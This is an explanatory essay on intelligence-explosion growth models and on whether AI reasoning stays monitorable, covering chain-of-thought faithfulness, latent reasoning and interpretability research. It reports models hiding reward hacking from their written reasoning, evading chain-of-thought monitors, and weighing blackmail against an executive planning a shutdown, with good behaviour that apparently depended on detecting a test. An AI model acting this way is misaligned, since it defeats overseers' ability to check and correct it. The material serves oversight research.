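The speed matters because people study AI systems one generation at a time. If the gap opened over 30 years, researchers could spend years on each generation and apply what they learned to the next. If it opened in six weeks, each system would be replaced before the first careful paper on it appeared. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that bigger jumps between releases would also take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.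 He expects faster AI research to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, which is one reason some people want to slow development down.

### Infinite computing power in four years

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky gave a simple illustration of a hard takeoff. Suppose computers as capable as human engineers take over the job of making computers faster, and need two years to double their speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing power becomes infinite after four years. (Ord credits Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, with the same model in 1985.)

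By the twentieth doubling, the machines would have about two minutes to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. They might manage the design in that time, but manufacturing depends on physical and chemical processes that don't speed up when the engineers think faster.

In the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson objected that the model didn't fit the history of computing. If the model means that improvement depends on the total thinking power of humanity, computers should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware's doubling time. If it means that improvement depends only on the thinking power devoted to hardware research, doubling the number of hardware researchers next year should halve the doubling time, which Hanson didn't think anyone would expect. He also doubted that a large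 team working on computers in 1700 would have sped things up much.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the illustration to introduce the idea of positive feedback, and that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for assuming an endless series of doublings, or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still expected very fast growth, because the illustration left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He guessed that a singularity would come between one hour and one year after somebody built a machine with superhuman scientific abilities.

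This reply defends positive feedback in general, but the dispute was about how strong the feedback would be. Damien Sullivan pointed out in the same debate that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He accepted that machines might eventually take over the remaining creative work, but saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

### Effort and difficulty

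Bostrom later expressed the disagreement as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power (the skilled effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If both double, the rate stays the same. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the available effort doubles each time, while the work needed for the next doubling never increases. Hanson's examples suggest that this work does increase.

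Bostrom's ratio is mainly a way of organising the question. Economists have since turned it into a model with quantities that people can try to measure. The version in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds on a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research output, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

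A feedback loop appears once better AI supplies more research:

1. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *g* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).
2. Suppose research output rises with the level of technology, so that *R* is proportional to *A*^*η*.
3. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λη*−*β*).
4. Define *r* as *λη*/*β*, which compares the return on research effort with the rising difficulty of new ideas. The growth rate is now proportional to *A*^(*β*(*r*−1)).

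The value *r* is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. As the technology advances, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The earlier toy calculation of compounding left out how long each round takes, but this model includes it. Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes six months. The level of technology has no natural units, so we can choose a scale on which *β* is 1.

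| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten doublings | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and *A* becomes infinite in the model after about 46 months. Yudkowsky's illustration is *r* = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. Even at *r* = 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, *A* rises about a thousandfold in ten years.

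### Estimates of the return

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that each year software became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4. The corresponding logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which give an *r* of 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates from two research groups, Forethought and Epoch AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought gave a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a narrower range in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The Epoch estimates are by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). The last column below shows the result of applying each central estimate to the example above.

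| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range | Ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 108 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 35 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 30 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 13 months |

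The ranges matter more than the central figures because they allow for both a slow takeoff and one that is over within a year. Ten doublings would take almost 48 years at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and about nine months at the top. The evidence also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and the returns might change once machines do it.

Using their model, Davidson and Houlden guessed at about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

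### More copies or better minds

Most of these models measure efficiency, so they imply that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli gives two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI has to become efficient enough that a fixed stock of computers can run more and more automated researchers. It also has to become capable enough that the share of research tasks only people can do keeps shrinking. If that share doesn't shrink fast enough, those tasks limit the pace of the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

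Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still required people. If people had to do all the work at the start, 40% would be left for them after one doubling, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

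Tadepalli puts the return on the capability side at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, after allowing for the part of this growth that came from bigger computers. Efficiency, at 1.07, is the more likely bottleneck. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published evidence varies. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

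Whether people could understand the result also depends on whether AI becomes more efficient or more capable. Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with more and faster researchers, and does not model a real intelligence explosion. In Vinge's terms, such a model predicts only weak superhumanity, which people could still understand piece by piece.

Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. An intelligence explosion could then start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and end with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Each of those 30 million would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap in capability between the best expert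 and a median one.

Median experts can usually follow the best expert's finished work, even if they couldn't have produced it. It is hard to judge whether they could still follow it if the gap were three times as large, partly because capability has no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Depending on the scale, a gap three times as large could mean work that experts could learn from a hard textbook or work that no textbook could explain.

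### Experiments need computers

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers, but leaves out the computing power they need for their experiments. If an AI laboratory suddenly had ten times as many researchers but the same number of computers, many of the researchers would spend their time waiting to test their ideas.

How much this would slow progress depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, research labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so an explosion could plausibly go ahead without more computers. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that the best AI models require, they were strong complements, so more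 thinking achieved little without more computing power. The data were limited, especially on wages and on how much computing power laboratories used for research.

The second model seems closer to how the laboratories work, though they may not have to work that way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on work other than the final training of released models. It also cites evidence that recent improvements in training methods help large models much more than small ones. If that always holds, even a brilliant new method may be of little use until somebody builds the computers to exploit it. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large computers because they had such computers and were looking for ways to use them. An automated researcher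 without them might look for other kinds of methods.

More capable AI can also earn money to buy more computers, which could relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software, because it requires making chips and building data centres.

### How short a round can get

Ord raises a different problem with Yudkowsky's illustration and all the models above with *r* greater than 1, which is that they reach infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen literally, but it affects how people picture the last stage of a takeoff.

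He calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. A finite number of rounds can't produce an infinite total, however much each round adds. So growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, and for that the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. If every round took at least a week, for example, the machine's ability couldn't reach infinity in finite time, even if each round squared it.

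An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions and tools, in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if nobody improves the underlying model. Developing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

In a path he thinks likely, AI progress speeds up as machines take over the research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can't fall much further, progress continues at a fast but roughly steady rate, then levels off near some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself, because neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data might reach their own limits first. A fast takeoff could therefore stop at a mind that people could still understand.

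The absence of an infinite spike is not very reassuring. Ord notes that if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

The best evidence about how far AI development has been automated comes from the AI companies, and each company measures something different. Anthropic sorted its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic didn't publish the individual ratings.

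This measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, one task after another, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. Even the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic in October is not yet a self-sustaining explosion, which would require the pace to keep rising without more people or computers.

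Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued on the economist Noah Smith's blog that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He noted that Anthropic's chart showed Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously. He also cited OpenAI's figures on how often its models finished real research tasks without help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks suggests a recent OpenAI model would achieve that rate on tasks of roughly four hours.

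Naam accepts that these are different kinds of task, and a company's researchers may well give a model harder problems as it improves. The difference in level doesn't affect Tadepalli's estimate, which depends only on how fast the horizon grows. A more serious problem for Tadepalli is that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. If the horizon on real research tasks is barely growing, the human share of research may be shrinking much more slowly than he calculated from METR's tests.

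### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more direct estimate of the loop's strength. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask what one extra point has to achieve:

1. Raising the score by one point takes software that is about 15% more efficient.
2. On past trends, making software 15% more efficient takes about 15% more research effort.
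3. So each new point has to increase research effort by at least 15%, or it will not pay for the next one.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave engineers no speed-up. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. This 9% gain per point is below the threshold.

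Since 9% is more than half of 15%, this suggests the loop would have to be less than twice as strong to produce an explosion, compared with the five to ten times Naam claims. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only about 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be roughly three to seven times stronger. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from how much one trusts engineers' own estimates of their productivity.

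The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

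A loop that passes the threshold may also fall below it again. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each costing $50 million, and AI is good at improving only the second. Halving the cost of the second saves $25 million, but halving it again saves only $12.5 million. Even if AI made it free, the total would still be $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, so a first acceleration might produce systems far beyond people at optimising code and proving theorems but much less advanced at judgement or long-term planning. In that case people would stop understanding AI's work in some subjects years before others.

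Forecasts differ as much as the measurements. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, since even if an AI could build its successor without help, new ideas could still become harder to find faster than its abilities improve.

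Ord doubts that any such measurement can settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the whole future path, and laboratories can measure only the part they have reached. A return above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion and a return below 1 is some evidence against it, but the evidence is weak either way because the estimates are noisy and close to 1.

### Time to study each generation

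Suppose each doubling in the earlier example is a new generation of AI systems. A team studying them needs three months to understand the first generation, and 20% longer for each one after that, because the systems get more complicated. The team falls behind when a generation takes longer to study than to replace.

| | First generation the team can't finish in time | Time until it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
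| *r* = 1.2 | 4th | 16 months |
| *r* = 1 | 5th | 24 months |
| *r* = 0.8 | 17th | 27½ years |

Accelerating and steady growth differ by only eight months here, while slowing growth gives the team more than 25 extra years. In that time universities could train new specialists, and interpretability researchers could develop better methods. Deutsch's remedy of enhancing people's own thinking would also take years to develop, so it is of little use in a takeoff that lasts months. The team could use AI to speed up its studies, but would then have to trust systems much like the ones it was trying to understand.

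Slower growth doesn't guarantee that people keep up. In this example, they eventually fall behind at all three speeds. At *r* = 0.8, they would stay ahead indefinitely only if each generation were less than about 15% harder to study than the last, because the time available grows by about 15% per generation.

How much a slow takeoff helps also depends on why people fail to understand. If Deutsch is right that they lack only time and memory, the speed of the takeoff determines most of what they can grasp in practice. If some of a machine's concepts are closed to human minds, as McGinn's argument would allow, even a takeoff lasting centuries would end with a machine that people could not fully understand. They would still have longer to notice which questions they had stopped making progress on, and to decide what to do about the systems that could answer them.

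## Whether machine reasoning stays readable

How long people need to study an AI system depends partly on how much of its reasoning they can read. Today's language models can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text, but it may omit important parts of the reasoning. The full reasoning is in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes each piece of text. People can so far interpret only a small part of these numbers.

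### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't flow back down the stack, so results from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes a token and then takes it as input.

Suppose one pass through a model's layers can do at most ten steps of reasoning in a row, and a problem needs 100 steps, each depending on the one before. The model then needs at least ten passes and has to write something down between passes. Someone reading those notes may be able to see how it reached its answer.

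Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, gives people a real but fragile chance to catch dangerous behaviour. The paper's many co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They give two reasons why a chain of thought may be informative. A model needs to write out its reasoning to complete hard tasks, and it tends to do so even on easier tasks that it could complete silently.

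A model's written reasoning is much better evidence of its plans when the model needs to write the reasoning out than when it only tends to. If a harmful plan takes a hundred dependent steps, some of the planning has to pass through the text. But the model could work out a five-step plan in its activations, so an innocent-looking chain of thought proves very little about a plan that short.

These texts are also worth taking seriously because developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its chain of thought, so the text can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the text and flag such cases for people to review.

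The argument about layers shows only that the text must carry information, not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words with completely different meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned to write from human text. This depends on how companies train models today, which could change.

### Testing whether the text is honest

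Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. To test this, they ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Both mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

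The same researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most of the tasks.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answers of 12 models that anyone can download. In 55.4% of those cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the chain of thought.

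These results look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies used different models and questions. The percentages also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A response such as "the professor says C, but let me check" mentions the hint without disclosing that the model followed it.

Following a hint is also easy, so a model has no need to write about it. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR made the hints harder in "CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite 'Unfaithfulness'" (2025). When models had to work out what a hint meant before they could use it, their chains of thought nearly always showed them doing so. The hint experiments therefore cast more doubt on whether models tend to write down their reasoning than on whether they need to when it is difficult. This is reassuring about our ability to spot long, complicated plans, but much less so about influences that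 take a single step, such as a bias towards pleasing the user or a suspicion that the question is a test.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility from coverage. It uses "legibility" narrowly, to mean whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. The hint experiments mostly found failures of coverage in text that was easy to follow.

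### What pushes reasoning out of plain language

A model's written reasoning can also become harder to read. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of solving a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, whether or not it was in plain English. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with older training methods, in which people wrote or judged nearly all the material that shaped a model. They warn that the reasoning might become less readable, especially if companies greatly increase the computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

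Some machine reasoning has already become harder to read. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero mixed languages within a chain of thought. It had trained the model by reinforcement learning without first showing it human examples of reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered performance.

Later that year, Apollo Research and OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training". The model kept using words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers" in ways that were hard to interpret, sometimes in ungrammatical strings.

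The odd words in a model's reasoning might be verbal tics that training never removed because they didn't reduce its reward. They might also carry meaning that the model uses later. Researchers can test this by deleting or replacing the words and letting the model continue. If its answers stay the same, the words probably had little effect on them.

Penalties for length can also make reasoning harder to read. Every token takes time and money to generate, so developers have a reason to reward short reasoning. But a phrase such as "this works because the two sides must be equal" may help a human reader more than it helps the model. Under a length penalty, a model might drop such phrases first and then start skipping steps. Korbak and colleagues list this as a risk, and nobody has established how much a chain of thought can be shortened before people can no longer follow it.

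Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less complete by trying to improve what it says. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. Even training that targets only the final answer can have some of this effect, because the same network writes both the answer and the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore decline to recommend that companies show chains of thought to users. Users could report problems, but companies would be under pressure to make the text look respectable.

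The biggest change would be latent reasoning, which a model does in its internal numbers without writing it out as text. If engineers let the earlier example model, which can do ten steps in a pass, run its layers ten times before it produces a token, it can do all 100 steps without writing any of them down. The argument that it must write out intermediate steps then no longer applies.

Latent reasoning is also attractive because it can carry more information from step to step than text can. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. An activation might consist of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits. Much of that is redundant, but a model that has to put its intermediate results into words may still lose something useful each time.

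### GPT-6 Astra

This became a practical problem in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for control, up from 16.1% for Sol. The more detailed safety document, quoted by Gizmodo, calls the fall in monitorability "substantial".

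OpenAI said its findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI therefore reported a decline in people's ability to check the model's reasoning, not a sign that its aims had got worse. But as models get better at controlling what they write, a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong becomes weaker evidence that they are behaving well.

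It isn't clear how much the looped design contributed, because Astra differs from Sol in other ways, including its training. According to Fortune, several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent. They feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in a way people couldn't follow at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

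OpenAI said that preserving the chain of thought remained a core goal, but concluded that the results also showed a need for ways to audit models without relying on it. The main alternative is to read the models' activations.

### Finding concepts in the numbers

At each layer, a model represents its current position in the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. The further the point lies in the "France" direction, the more strongly France features in the model's processing.

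The simplest way to find such a direction is a probe. Researchers collect activations from texts that involve France and texts that don't, then compute the direction that best separates them. This works only for concepts they thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that restriction. This second network learns its own large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name it. A direction that nobody has managed to name might be an alien concept, one that can't be translated into human terms, or it might be a meaningless by-product of the method.

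A direction might also correlate with the model's reasoning without contributing to it. Researchers test this by changing the activation along that direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

Researchers have no agreed figure for how much of a model's behaviour these methods explain. In 2024 OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the rebuilt versions had lost a lot of information. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the steps behind individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These results measure different things, but in both cases the researchers still had most of the model's behaviour left to explain.

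### A workspace of unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. They drew on a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously but broadcasts a small selection of information to many systems at once. People can report that selection and reason with it. The researchers asked whether language models had developed something that plays a similar role. They took no position on whether a model has experiences.

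Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

1. Take an activation *h* at some layer and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the model's last layer, both at that point in the text and later. These effects form a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 different texts. The average, *J*, leaves out effects peculiar to one context and keeps the general tendency of an activation to make the model say certain words.
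3. To read a new activation, compute softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)). Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning its last layer into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output at some point, whether or not it ever does. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively higher layers.

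The researchers replaced one word's pattern in the activations with another's to test whether the model was using these words or whether the words only reflected work done elsewhere.

| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer → rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
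| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the swap changed an intermediate step that the model had not written out. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

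As the last row shows, the model writes Spanish automatically, whatever the workspace contains. When the researchers suppressed the workspace's most active contents, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This suggests that the chain of thought and the workspace partly do the same job, and that a model with less room to write has to hold more in its activations.

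The workspace typically holds around 25 word patterns at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. But for the kind of reasoning that a model can report, this small readable part seems to have most of the influence on its answers. In another test, the researchers split each concept's representation into the part inside the workspace, typically 6% or 7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest did so only 5% of the time.

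### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single token, and it shows almost nothing intelligible in the first third of the layers. Either those layers contain no verbal content or the lens can't detect it. The swaps also worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace.

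The restriction to words matters most for the question of incomprehensibility. The researchers searched only for things a model could say, so what they found was readable. A concept with no word in any human language would not appear on the list, except perhaps as a strange combination of words. Their separate analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that most of what lies outside the workspace is grammar and other low-level processing. That is some evidence against a hidden store of alien thoughts in these models, but such thoughts seem least likely in models trained on human writing, as these were.

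A list of words also doesn't show the reasoning that connects them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in its workspace, yet the model never blackmailed anyone in this test. A security guard reading about burglaries also has burglary in mind, so we can infer little about intent from the presence of a word.

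The lens was more useful when the researchers combined it with an intervention. The workspace also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as staged. When the researchers turned off patterns like these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. Nobody could have learned this from its answers alone.

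Most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, studying its own models. Anthropic has released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is far from an independent replication of the main results.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

A language model learns from human text, so it isn't surprising that many of its concepts are human ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better place to look for alien concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations.

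Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that humans did not already have. They started from positions where AlphaZero rated one line of play clearly above the others it had evaluated. For each position, they searched AlphaZero's activations for a direction that scored higher at every step of the top-rated line than at the matching step of the rejected ones. They kept the number of non-zero values in each direction as small as possible, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

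They then applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI got better at similar positions after studying examples of it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The concept also had to be new, meaning that AlphaZero's own games captured it better than a collection of human games did.

One of the surviving concepts involves a position where White has a strong attack. Most strong players would capture with the rook and keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and eases the pressure on Black's king, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

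They therefore taught with examples and no verbal explanations. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

| | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
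| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If that is right, the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before, and the group's total rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle or from an easier final set. In their paper in the journal PNAS, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) called the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

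The scores also measure how often the players found AlphaZero's moves, not how well they understood the reasons for them. A player could learn to expect quiet queen moves in such positions without seeing what the moves achieve. The players' comments suggest that they appreciated the plans, but nobody tested whether they went on to win more games.

If the result holds up, it shows that a machine can have useful concepts that people lack and that at least some people can learn them, even without words. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, those concepts were outside what people already understood but were not alien.

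The AlphaZero study can't show that alien concepts don't exist, because its method selected concepts that were easy to teach and might well have discarded any that nobody could learn. But failing the filter doesn't make a concept alien. Many of the 97.6% that failed were probably noise, or directions that contained no useful knowledge, and the student that failed to learn them was another AI.

The students were also among the best chess players alive. Chess gave them a shared board, fixed rules and a vocabulary built up over centuries. A machine's new idea in biology or military strategy might come with none of these, and the people deciding whether to act on it would rarely be among the field's top experts.

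### Does readability fall as capability rises?

More capable models take on longer tasks, which gives them more to write down. But they can also do more in a single pass, so they need to write less for any given task. If a task takes 1,000 dependent steps, a model that can do ten in a pass has to write at least 99 notes, while one that can do 50 needs only 19. Whether the text becomes more or less revealing depends on which grows faster, the length of the tasks or the amount of reasoning done within each pass. Designs with loops increase the reasoning within each pass without making tasks longer.

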